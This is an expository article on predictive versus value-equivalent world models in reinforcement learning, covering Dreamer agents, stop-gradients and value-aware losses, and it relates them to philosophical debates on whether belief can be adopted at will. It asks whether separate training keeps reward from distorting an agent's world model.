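# Predictive and Value-Equivalent World Models in Reinforcement Learning, and Whether Separate Training Protects Beliefs from Reward

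## World models, reward and involuntary belief

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high total score. Some agents learn only which actions lead to high scores, while others also learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation, and use it to work out consequences before they act. Designers disagree about how to train the world model. A predictive model is trained to match what happens, whether or not it affects the score. A value-equivalent model only has to give the right answers when the agent calculates how good its options are, and may be wrong about everything else. The choice matters for safety because the score might distort the agent's picture of the world. The debate over that risk draws on an older one in philosophy about whether people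 can believe things at will.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the agent's situation, an action $a$ is a choice available in that state, and the reward $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking that action. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Often the agent sees only part of the state, for instance through a camera, and has to keep an internal summary of what it has seen.

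The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The value function is the total to expect from each state under a given policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an expected discounted sum. With $R_i$ for the reward that the agent earns $i$ moves from now, it is

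$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s, \text{ follow } \pi\right].$$

Nobody has to add up that endless sum directly. The Bellman operator takes any guess $v$ at the value function and returns another:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \Big).$$

The operation replaces the guess for a state's value with the reward for the next move plus the discounted guess for the state that move leads to. Repeating it makes any starting guess converge to the true $v_\pi$. Suppose there is one state, every move earns 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A first guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches the true value, 10.

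The agent, however, does not know $r$ or $p$. A model-free agent instead estimates values from sampled experience. A model-based agent learns approximations, $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$, and runs the same calculation with them. Planning with a learned model means computing what would happen instead of trying it. An agent can plan at the moment of decision, by searching through imagined sequences of moves and taking the first move of the best one. It can also plan in the background, by training its policy on imagined experience before it has to act. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes Dyna, a 1990 design that trains the policy on both real and imagined experience. In all these cases, an error in $\tilde r$ or $\tilde p$ directly affects the values, because the Bellman operator contains no check of the model against the world.

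### Loss, gradient and stop-gradient

Dreamer, a family of agents that practise in imagination, shows how the training works. A Dreamer agent has three main parts, each a neural network with many adjustable parameters. The world model turns observations into an internal state $h$ and predicts how $h$ will change. The value estimate $V(h)$ approximates the value function. The policy $\pi(a|h)$ picks actions.

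A loss is a number that measures how badly a network is doing. Its gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L$, where $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the step size. The chain rule gives the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every quantity used to compute it. So when one network feeds another, a loss meant for the second will also change the first, unless something stops the gradient from passing between them.

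A stop-gradient is the block. The expression $\mathrm{sg}(x)$ has the same value as $x$ in the calculation, but its slope counts as zero. Dreamer's value estimate has the loss

$$L_{\text{value}} = \sum_t \left(V(h_t) - \mathrm{sg}(G_t)\right)^2,$$

where the target $G_t$ combines the rewards along an imagined path with $V$'s own estimates of what comes later. Without the block, training could close the gap by dragging the target towards the estimate. With it, only the estimate moves. The policy has the loss

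$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\left(G_t - V(h_t)\right)\,\log \pi(a_t|h_t).$$

The bracket is positive when an action turned out better than expected, and a gradient descent step then makes that action more likely. Here the block prevents that step from changing the predicted rewards inside $G_t$, which are used to evaluate the policy.

The world model has its own loss. In Murphy's simplified version, this loss is the sum of two terms, neither of which includes reward. The first is the error in reconstructing the observation, and the second is the difference between the internal state the model predicted and the one it formed after receiving the observation. However, Dreamer also has a reward predictor, with an additional loss.

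Gradients from both losses can still reach the world model despite the stop-gradients in these formulas, because the world model produces the state $h_t$, which also appears outside the stop-gradients. To block this path, a programmer must either put $h_t$ inside a stop-gradient there too or let each loss update only the parameters of its own part. "Separate training" will mean that the world model trains on its own loss and that the reward-maximising gradient, defined next, never changes the world model's parameters.

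### Two different "reward gradients"

People use "reward gradient" for two signals that behave quite differently. The reward-prediction gradient comes from comparing a predicted reward with the observed one. Grimm and colleagues give the common choice of loss, the average of $(r - \tilde r)^2$ over states and actions. For a single observation, the downhill step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 2\eta\,\left(r(s,a) - \tilde r_\theta(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta\, \tilde r_\theta(s,a).$$

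The reward-maximising gradient has no such comparison in it. It moves parameters in whatever direction raises a total $J$, which may be reward actually earned or reward the model predicts:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

This is the normal way to improve a policy, and Dyna's policy update has this form. Such an update could cause problems if $\theta$ included the world model.

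Suppose the model predicts a reward of 5 and the agent receives 3. The reward-prediction gradient lowers the prediction until it reaches 3. A gradient that maximises predicted reward raises the prediction above 5, and would raise it even if it were already correct. If $J$ is the reward actually earned, the effect on accuracy is harder to predict, because the gradient changes the model's parameters in whatever direction leads to behaviour that earns more, which may or may not make the model more accurate.

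Both signals carry information about reward into a model, so the fact that reward entered the training establishes very little unless we know which signal carried it. A model can also be trained without either. The standard loss for the transition probabilities measures how far $\tilde p$ diverges from $p$ and does not include reward.

### Believing for a reward

The closest human equivalent to a world model is a set of beliefs, and the closest equivalent to a reward-maximising gradient acting on it would be a person believing something because holding the belief benefits them. Kant thought the will could not directly influence belief in this way. If it could, he wrote, people would constantly be inventing "chimeras of a happy condition" and holding them to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) quotes the remark in its historical section.

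Kant's side is now called doxastic involuntarism, the view that no one can form a belief simply by deciding to. *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* (Roeber, 2019) describes it as holding that people can perform various actions at will but can never believe any proposition at will. According to *Belief, Agency, and the Spontaneity of Consciousness* (Li, 2026), it is now the mainstream position, largely because of two articles, one by Bernard Williams and one by William Alston.

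Involuntarists deny only that people have direct control over their beliefs. Most people can picture a pine tree just by deciding to, but involuntarists think no one can acquire a belief that way. Indirect control means acting so that one will come to believe something, such as by choosing what to read or whom to spend time with, and Li notes that no one denies that people have it. Pascal relied on indirect control when he advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to go to mass and take the holy water, since belief might follow. Alston drew finer distinctions. Someone holding a book can settle at once what they believe about the first word on page 3 by opening it and looking, while other beliefs take a long effort, like training for a marathon, that often fails.

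In *Problems of the Self*, Williams argued that the nature of belief makes believing at will impossible, whereas an inability to blush at will would only be a fact about how human bodies happen to work. Beliefs aim at truth. Someone who could acquire a belief at will could acquire it whether or not it was true, and would know this. Afterwards they could not, in full consciousness, regard it as a belief, something they take to be true, while also knowing that they had acquired it at will. So they could never recognize that they had done it, and Williams asks how anyone could know they had such a power.

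Williams's second reason was that an ordinary belief about the world depends on a regular connection between the surroundings, the senses and the resulting state, which a state produced at will would lack. He extended this to an imagined machine that makes statements based on internal "B-states", which fall short of full belief because the machine cannot lie or keep its views to itself. He held that even a B-state requires the regular connection. This is probably the more useful of his two reasons for questions about machines, since it does not depend on the believer knowing anything about itself.

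Alston's 1988 argument that belief is involuntary rests on experience. He asked readers to try to believe, right now, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain, and then to suppose that someone offers them $500 million for succeeding. He was sure he couldn't do it and doubted that anyone could. He thought that when the evidence is unclear, people who seem to choose a belief are usually doing something else, such as adopting a working hypothesis. Alston also infers that we cannot drop an obviously true belief from the fact that we cannot adopt an obviously false one. A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), objects that ceasing to believe something is not the same as believing the opposite. The evidence is also mostly introspection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as lacking in systematic rigour.

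If Williams was right, anything that has beliefs, including a machine, is unable to adopt them at will, and no designer needs to arrange this. If the inability is only a fact about human psychology, a machine could lack it, and a designer would have to build it in.

Jonathan Bennett agreed with Williams's conclusion and spent a year trying to prove it, but he reports at the start of *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (1990) that he failed. He asked whether a bribe could get someone to believe something without supplying evidence for it or prompting an intermediate step, such as a visit to a hypnotist. Against Williams's first reason, he invented the community of Credam, whose members can occasionally will themselves to believe something for which they already have some evidence. They then forget how they acquired the belief. They know they have this power, but they never know that a particular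 belief they hold came from it. Bennett also pointed out that both of Williams's reasons, if they worked, would rule out acquiring beliefs by hypnosis, which Williams accepted as possible.

Bennett's own explanation started from the idea that a belief is a disposition to behave in certain ways. A disposition rests on some underlying physical state, so no one can acquire a belief without also changing that state, which seemed to explain why no one acquires a belief "just like that". He gave up this explanation after five friends separately objected that an arm also has to go up in some exact manner that nobody aims at, yet people raise their arms at will.

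Bennett considered the objection that it is logically possible for a creature to be wired so that wanting to believe something, because of a promised reward, immediately causes the belief. He accepted this but denied that such a creature would believe voluntarily. If someone wished that their arm would rise by itself, and the wish made it rise, they would not have raised it. A reward-maximising gradient that reached a world model looks much more like this wiring than like a decision, because beliefs would follow the payoff without anyone choosing to believe anything. Involuntary belief in the strict sense is therefore not quite the protection one would want, which is that payoff does not cause the belief, by choice or otherwise.

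People don't fully have that property either. Wishful thinking, or believing something because one wants it to be true, is common and needs no decision. Williams granted that people deceive themselves, and described a father who has strong evidence that his son drowned and considers paying a hypnotist to make him believe otherwise. If the father wants his son to be alive, the plan is incoherent, because hypnosis won't bring that about. If he wants relief from misery, Williams thought the plan was coherent but deeply irrational, partly because it has no natural end, since the father would also have to lose every other belief that points to the death.

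Some philosophers reject involuntarism. Their usual examples involve evidence that could go either way, like Carl Ginet's driver who is fifty miles from home, isn't sure the front door is locked, and decides to believe it is. *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* (Vermaire, 2022) argues that the thesis is either false or trivial. Anyone who wants to believe that the office lights are on can switch them on, and a future pill might make weak evidence seem convincing. These cases leave only the claim that no one can intentionally acquire a belief by finding their present evidence convincing on their present standards, and a person with a large reward at stake would have no reason to keep those standards fixed. A limit on a machine could likewise achieve little if it blocked one route from reward to belief but left an equally good one open.

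If people cannot adopt a belief just because they would be rewarded for holding it, a machine might be given the same inability. One proposal is to train its world model separately, so that the reward-maximising gradient does not change the world model.

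## The case for training a world model on prediction alone

People who design predictive world models defend them for their performance rather than their safety. They argue that an agent learns more from predicting everything it observes than from reward alone, and that the resulting model has more uses. They lose little by keeping the reward-maximising gradient out of the model, because prediction already gives the model plenty to learn from.

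An agent receives one number as its reward at each step, and in many tasks that number is nearly always zero. In the video game Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond must first gather materials and craft a series of tools. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, gave this task to DreamerV3, with sparse rewards along a sequence of twelve items and episodes of up to 36,000 steps. At each step the agent also received a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Neighbouring pixels are mostly similar, so the difference in information between image and reward is much smaller than 12,288 to one. But images provide a training signal from the first step, whereas a model can predict reward perfectly by always outputting zero until the agent receives its first reward.

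A model of the whole scene can also serve goals that nobody had in mind during training. The transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ contain no reward, so an agent with a new reward function can keep its learned $\tilde p$, replace $\tilde r$ and run the Bellman calculation again. This works only if the model kept the details that the new goal depends on, which is a reason to make it predict everything. For DreamerV3 this benefit was hypothetical. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the same paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained a separate agent for every task and described transfer between tasks as something world models could potentially allow.

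Prediction also needs no reward labels, so a model can learn from ordinary video. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) point out in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that running a half-trained policy on a physical robot is often unsafe, and that learning from existing recordings would avoid this.

*On Learning to Think* (2015) traces the basic design to a 1990 system with a predictor and a controller. The predictor learned to forecast the controller's inputs, including reward signals, and the controller then trained on those forecasts while the predictor's weights stayed fixed. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) used a vision model that compressed each video frame, a memory model that predicted what came next, and a simple controller that only computed a weighted sum of their outputs. The vision and memory models were fully trained before the controller started to learn,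 as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains.

### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 trains all its parts at once, while the agent collects experience. The Dreamer papers call the policy the actor and the value estimate the critic.

The simplified Dreamer described earlier had a single internal state. DreamerV3 splits it into a memory $h_t$ of earlier steps and an encoding $z_t$ of the current observation. For each step of recorded experience, the world model does the following:

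1. It updates the memory from the previous memory, encoding and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. It predicts the next encoding from memory alone, as a probability distribution $p(z_t|h_t)$.
3. It takes in the observation $x_t$ and samples the actual encoding from a second distribution, $q(z_t|h_t,x_t)$.
4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ it reconstructs the observation, predicts the reward $r_t$ and predicts $c_t$, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. A separate output network, called a head, makes each prediction.

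Reconstruction is meant to keep the encoding informative. The decoder, the head that redraws the image, receives only $h_t$ and $z_t$, so all information about the observation has to pass through the model's hidden state, as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains.

Training adjusts all the world model's parameters together to reduce the sum over time of $L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}}$. The prediction loss is

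$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\log p(x_t|h_t,z_t) - \log p(r_t|h_t,z_t) - \log p(c_t|h_t,z_t).$$

Each term is low when the model gave a high probability to what happened. The other two losses compare the predicted encoding with the actual one:

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t|h_t,x_t))\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\right]\right)$$

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p(z_t|h_t))\right]\right)$$

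KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Both losses compute the same divergence and differ only in where the stop-gradient is placed. $L_{\text{dyn}}$ holds the actual encoding fixed and moves the prediction towards it, while $L_{\text{rep}}$ makes encodings easier to predict by moving them towards a fixed prediction.

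Rewarding predictability in this way is risky because the easiest encoding to predict is a useless one that is the same for every image. DreamerV3 therefore gives $L_{\text{rep}}$ only a tenth of the weight. It also uses free bits, which is the "max" in the formulas. Once the divergence falls below 1, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero, so training concentrates on $L_{\text{pred}}$. Earlier world models needed a different weight for visually complex scenes than for simple games where single pixels matter. Hafner and colleagues found that combining the small weight with free bits let them use one setting everywhere.

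The policy and the value estimate learn entirely from imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a state that the world model formed from real experience and runs for up to 16 steps. At each step, the policy chooses an action, and the world model updates its memory and predicts an encoding to use in place of a real observation. The reward and continuation heads supply $\hat r_t$ and $\hat c_t$. These steps don't use the decoder, which saves a lot of computation. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that DreamerV2, the previous version, could simulate 2,500 imagined sequences in parallel on one graphics chip.

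The program then works backwards along the imagined path to compute the target $G_t$, starting from $G_T = V_T$ at the last step:

$$G_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\,\hat c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,V_{t+1} + \lambda\, G_{t+1}\right).$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on imagined rewards further along the path rather than on the value estimate for the next state. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about a twentieth of its size, so the value estimate has to account for nearly all rewards beyond the 16 imagined steps. During real play, the agent samples actions from its policy without searching ahead.

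### Where the gradients stop

The table lists DreamerV3's losses and which of them change the world model.

| Loss | What it does | Changes the world model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Moves the redrawn image towards the observed one | Yes |
| Reward and continuation | Moves the predictions towards what happened | Yes |
| KL terms | Bring predicted and actual encodings together | Yes |
| Value, on imagined paths | Moves the value estimate towards $G_t$ | No |
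| Value, on replayed experience | Moves the value estimate towards a return that includes observed rewards | Yes |
| Policy | Makes actions with better imagined returns more likely | No |

PyTorch's guide *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* describes a training cycle that detaches the states computed from real experience, by putting them inside a stop-gradient, before using them to start imagined paths. The policy and the value estimate can use these states as input but can't change how the world model produces them.

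A gradient can also pass through a world model without changing it. For tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force of a robot's joint, the 2023 version of DreamerV3 calculated how a small change in the action would change the predicted return. This calculation ran backwards through the model's imagined steps, but training used the result to update only the policy. The 2025 version instead handles all actions with the $\log \pi$ formula given earlier, which doesn't need a gradient through the model.

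In the 2023 paper, Hafner and colleagues wrote that the three networks learn "without sharing gradients". The 2025 paper drops the phrase, which no longer fits because the paper adds the fifth loss in the table. This loss fits the value estimate to real recorded experience as well as to imagined paths. According to PyTorch, it also trains the world model's encoding when the states it uses are still attached to the computation graph. The 2025 paper also refers to reward and value prediction gradients that shape the encoding. So part of the value estimate's gradient reaches the world model, but the policy's gradient never does.

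The reward head is part of the world model, so reward influences what the encoder learns to represent. Suppose a diamond takes up two pixels of the image. Leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error, so an encoder trained only on images might lose it. Once the agent has earned a reward for collecting a diamond, an encoding without diamonds leads to wrong reward predictions, and the resulting gradient changes the encoder until $z_t$ tracks them. Because this gradient comes from errors in predicting reward, encoding diamonds that aren't there would not help reduce the loss.

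Reward probably has a modest influence on DreamerV3's world model. The reconstruction loss adds up errors over the whole image, while reward contributes a single term, and Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depends mainly on reconstruction. Very large rewards don't have a proportionately larger influence, because the reward head divides the range of possible rewards into bins and learns a probability for each. Its loss depends on those probabilities and not on the size of the reward. The world model therefore still counts as separately trained, even though it receives some information about reward.

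### Dreamer 4 brings reward in later

Dreamer 4 first trains a world model without having it predict reward. The training data are 2,541 hours of Minecraft gameplay, including mouse and keyboard actions, that paid players recorded for an earlier project called VPT. The agent never plays the game during training.

In the first of three phases, a network called a tokenizer learns to compress video frames by reconstructing them from inputs with random patches missing. The designers then freeze the tokenizer and train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. Training adds a random amount of noise to each compressed frame, and the transformer learns to recover the clean version. After training, it can generate a new frame from pure noise in four passes. The designers also add a little noise to the past frames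 it uses, so that small errors in one generated frame don't ruin later ones.

Most of this learning doesn't require recorded actions. Where actions are missing, a learned placeholder replaces them, and the model has to predict a wider range of outcomes. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but with actions for only part of it, then checked how well the generated video followed the player's actions. On their scale, a model trained with no actions scored 0% and one trained with all of them scored 100%. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. When they supplied actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, the model still reached 76% and 80% in two other dimensions that look completely different.

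This is good evidence that a model can learn how a world works mostly by watching, though it comes from a single game. A model that had seen only the Overworld did poorly in the other dimensions, so videos of those dimensions were also necessary. The designers leave training on general internet video to future work.

The second phase of training introduces reward. The designers label sequences with 20 tasks, using events already noted in the recordings, and add "agent tokens" to the transformer that carry the current task. From these tokens, new heads learn to predict the player's next actions and the reward, while training on video prediction continues. The agent tokens can read everything else in the transformer, but nothing else can read them, so the task doesn't directly influence what the model predicts will happen. Without this restriction, the model could learn to expect a diamond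 because the task was to find one.

The restriction only covers information flowing forwards. Gradients flow backwards, so errors in predicted reward can still change weights that the transformer also uses to predict video. The loss for imitating players also changes those weights, and it uses only sequences in which a player completed a task. This makes the model more likely to choose successful actions, which is different from making it predict success more often after a given action. Hafner and colleagues train video prediction only on sequences drawn evenly from all the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations". If they also trained it on the successful sequences, digging would succeed more often in the training data than it really does.

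In the third phase, the designers freeze the transformer and the agent practises in imagination. The model generates the paths, the reward head scores them, and training changes only the policy head and a new value head. The policy's loss depends on whether each imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, but not on the size of the difference. Another term keeps the policy close to the one learned in the second phase by imitating human players. The reward-maximising gradient can't change the model's predictions or the predicted rewards, which makes this the cleanest separation in the Dreamer family.

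The designers report that also training the transformer in this phase brings small additional gains but takes more computation, and that the transformer then also needs the losses for video prediction, imitation and reward prediction to preserve those abilities. Evidently they expect the policy's gradient to damage the model without those losses. They seem to have frozen the transformer at least as much to save computation as to keep it accurate.

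Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. It succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. The task takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 crafted an iron pickaxe, the tool that diamonds require, in 29% of episodes. The best imitation-trained rival, which started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, did so in 11%. A fixed series of prompts led Dreamer 4 from one intermediate task to the next, so it didn't have to work out the order itself.

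The results without the third phase are perhaps stronger evidence for training on prediction. A policy that only imitated players did better when built on Dreamer 4's video model than on Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 was trained with far more data and computation. The video model had apparently learned things useful for acting by predicting video.

To test Dreamer 4's world model, a person played inside it and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Murphy points out that it is also slower to sample from than earlier Dreamer models, but it is accurate enough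 to train a policy without mixing in any real play.

### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

Supporters of prediction acknowledge that reconstruction may use model capacity on textures and backgrounds that have almost no bearing on any decision, because the decoder has to account for the whole image. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) grant that reconstruction gives dense feedback that often stabilises training, but they look for a less demanding source of it. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, has no decoder and predicts the encoding of the next image. Hauri and Zenke's *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), built from DreamerV3, does the same. Both agents still count as predictive, because the target comes from whatever the agent sees next, whether or not it matters for reward.

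A model that predicts encodings instead of pixels produces its own targets. Training can't change the pixels, because they come from the environment, but it can change the encoder. The model could therefore reach a perfect score by giving every image the same encoding and always predicting that one, a problem researchers call collapse.

Both designs begin with a stop-gradient on the target. Dreamer-CDP computes a list of numbers $u_t$ from each image, predicts it as $\hat u_t$ from the memory $h_t$, and has the loss

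$$L_{\text{CDP}} = -\sum_t \cos\left(\mathrm{sg}(u_t),\, \hat u_t\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The stop-gradient prevents training from pulling $u_t$ towards the prediction. The encoder still learns because the memory contains its encodings of earlier images, and training adjusts these to make the next one easier to predict.

A stop-gradient alone isn't enough to prevent collapse, since identical encodings would still give the lowest possible loss. Hauri and Zenke rely on earlier theoretical work suggesting that the predictor must nearly finish adapting to the current encodings before each change to the encoder, so they give the predictor a higher learning rate. Collapse remains possible in principle, but training doesn't seem to lead to it. On Crafter, a lightweight version of Minecraft, Dreamer-CDP performed about as well as DreamerV3.

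NE-Dreamer penalises collapse directly. A transformer predicts the next encoding from the history so far, and the program calculates, across a batch of examples, the correlation $C_{ij}$ between number $i$ in the predicted encodings and number $j$ in the actual ones. The loss, which the authors took from an image-learning method called Barlow Twins, is

$$L_{\text{NE}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda_{\text{BT}} \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

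where $\lambda_{\text{BT}}$ sets the weight of the second sum. A number that is the same for every image can't correlate with anything, so collapse leaves $C_{ii}$ at zero and the first sum high. The second sum discourages a subtler failure in which every number in the encoding tracks the same thing, such as the brightness of the scene.

NE-Dreamer did much better than DreamerV3 on navigation tasks that require memory. Almost all of the gain disappeared when Bredis and colleagues had the model match the encoding of the current image instead of the next one, so the benefit comes from predicting ahead. They then trained a decoder, without letting it affect the agent, to see what the encodings contained. In the examples they show, NE-Dreamer's encodings retained objects and room layout over time, while the objects that mattered for the task appeared in DreamerV3's encodings and then faded. These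 few selected examples are weak evidence that a model can retain this information without predicting pixels.

Without a decoder, however, reward prediction makes up a larger share of the training signal that shapes the encoding. Both agents keep the reward head, and its gradient still reaches the encoder. When Hauri and Zenke blocked that gradient, Dreamer-CDP's score fell somewhat, but far less than when they removed the prediction of encodings.

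## The case for accuracy only where value depends on it

A model that predicts encodings instead of pixels still has to predict everything the encodings contain, whether or not any decision depends on it. Supporters of value-equivalent models think this wastes capacity, since a network of a given size can represent only so much. The usual alternative is likelihood training, which makes the observed outcomes as probable as possible under the model. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called likelihood training "an overkill" because it ignores the decision problem the model will help solve.

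Their argument starts from how a planner uses a model. In the Bellman operator, the learned transition probabilities appear only inside the sum

$$\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

which is the expected value of the next state. Two models that give the same sum are interchangeable for that calculation, even if they disagree completely about where the agent will end up. If a delivery robot would be equally well placed in either of two loading bays, a model that predicts the wrong bay does no harm.

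Errors of the same size can also have very different effects. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot picking up a block with a two-fingered gripper. If the model misplaces the block slightly in one direction, the fingers still close around it. An equal error at right angles to the first can make the grasp fail. A model too small to avoid both errors should avoid the one that makes the grasp fail.

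### A loss for errors in value

Farahmand and colleagues train the model on the error in the expected value of the next state. Their approach, value-aware model learning, uses the loss

$$L_{\text{VA}} = \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,\max_{v\in\mathcal F}\Big(\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a)-\tilde p(s'|s,a)\big]\,v(s')\Big)^2.$$

Here $\nu(s,a)$ is how often each state and action occur together in the data, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of value functions the planner might use. The large brackets contain the difference between the true expected value and the expected value the model predicts. Nobody knows in advance which value function the planner will arrive at, so the loss uses the one in $\mathcal F$ that makes the model's error largest.

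A model that is very accurate by the likelihood standard is also accurate by this one. Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), shows this with a standard inequality, where KL is in natural units instead of bits:

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a)-\tilde p(s'|s,a)\big]\,v(s')\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p\,\|\,\tilde p\right]}\;\max_{s'}|v(s')|.$$

The reverse doesn't hold. In Farahmand's example, a planner's value functions give every state the same value. The value-aware loss is then zero for every model, however large its KL divergence from the truth, because any model's probabilities add up to 1. Likelihood training is therefore a sound choice when the model can get close to the truth. The case for a value-aware loss applies when the model can't, because the choice of loss then affects which errors remain.

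How much the two losses differ depends on $\mathcal F$. Suppose it contains every function whose value changes by at most $C$ for each unit of distance between states. For each state and action, the value-aware loss is then $C^2$ times the square of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn the model's prediction into the true distribution. The loss is therefore smaller when the model predicts a state near the true one than when it predicts a distant one, whereas likelihood has no built-in measure of distance between states.

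Zhu and colleagues attach two conditions to this result. The planner must use all of those functions. If it uses only some, the Wasserstein distance is just an upper limit on the value error, and minimising it may still use capacity on harmless errors. The true value function must also change gradually with distance, and small rewards don't guarantee this. For example, a robot one centimetre from the edge of a cliff may have a very different future from one that has just gone over it.

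The maximum over $\mathcal F$ makes the original loss hard to minimise. Farahmand's 2018 version replaces it with the value functions that the planner produces as it works. The planner uses value iteration, which repeats the Bellman calculation with the best action in each state instead of the actions of a fixed policy. Its first estimate $v_0$ is just the best immediate reward available in each state, so the first model only has to get the average of that quantity right. At each round $k$, training fits the model to $n$ recorded transitions by minimising

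$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(v_k(s'_i)-\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'|s_i,a_i)\,v_k(s')\Big)^2.$$

The planner then uses this model to compute $v_{k+1}$. The next round fits a model to that new function, so a model never has to be accurate for more than one value function at a time.

Farahmand proves that, for a fixed value function, value-aware training will probably produce a model whose squared error in expected value is no larger than the lowest error of any available model, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. Likelihood training gives no such guarantee, because even with unlimited data it may not select the model with the lowest such error. The theorem assumes independent samples and a convex set of possible models, and the models a neural network can represent generally don't form a convex set. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) noted that value-aware losses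 had so far brought little practical gain with deep networks.

### How tests narrow down the acceptable models

Instead of defining a loss first, Grimm and colleagues asked in 2020 which models a planner could use without any change in its results. Their definition starts from a chosen group of policies, $\Pi$, and a chosen group of functions of the state, $\mathcal V$. A model is value equivalent to the environment for those choices if

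$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v \quad\text{for every } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and every } v\in\mathcal V.$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ is the Bellman operator computed with the model instead of the real environment. Each pair of a policy and a function is a test of the model. The true model passes every test, and adding a test can only remove models from the acceptable class.

If models are tested with every policy and every function, only the true model passes, or none does if the agent's network can't represent the true one. For a function that is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, the expected value after an action is the probability of reaching that state. A model that passes this test for every action and every state therefore has all the transition probabilities right. If it also passes with a function that is 0 everywhere, it has the rewards right too.

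Far fewer tests are enough to get this result. A model that passes the tests for two functions also passes for any weighted sum of them, so testing the sum adds nothing. The same goes for policies that mix actions, so one policy per action, which always takes that action, is enough to cover every possible policy.

Grimm and colleagues also calculated how fast the class shrinks. Suppose the agent already knows the rewards and has to learn only the transition probabilities. If there are $m$ independent policies and $k$ functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, the class of value-equivalent models has at most

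$$|\mathcal S|\,\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk\big)$$

dimensions, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The dimension is the number of quantities that can still vary freely. Take four states, two actions and two policies, one for each action. The bound is 24 with one function, 16 with two, 8 with three and 0 with four. Each function removes eight dimensions because it fixes one number, the expected value of the next state, for each of the eight combinations of state and action.

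The figure of 24 doesn't rule anything out. A model of this environment has 32 transition probabilities, but the four for each state and action must add up to 1, so only 24 can vary freely. The bound doesn't separately account for this constraint. With the constraint included, one function whose value differs between states cuts the class to 16 dimensions, and three suitable functions determine the model completely. In a large environment, though, fully determining the model still takes nearly as many functions as there are states, so a planner that uses only a few leaves most of the model unconstrained.

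The agent's limits can determine which functions to test. Suppose it computes every value estimate as a weighted sum of 50 fixed features of the state. Any model that passes the tests for those 50 features under every policy the agent can follow is as good for its planning as the true model, even if the environment has a million states.

### An example where likelihood selects the wrong model

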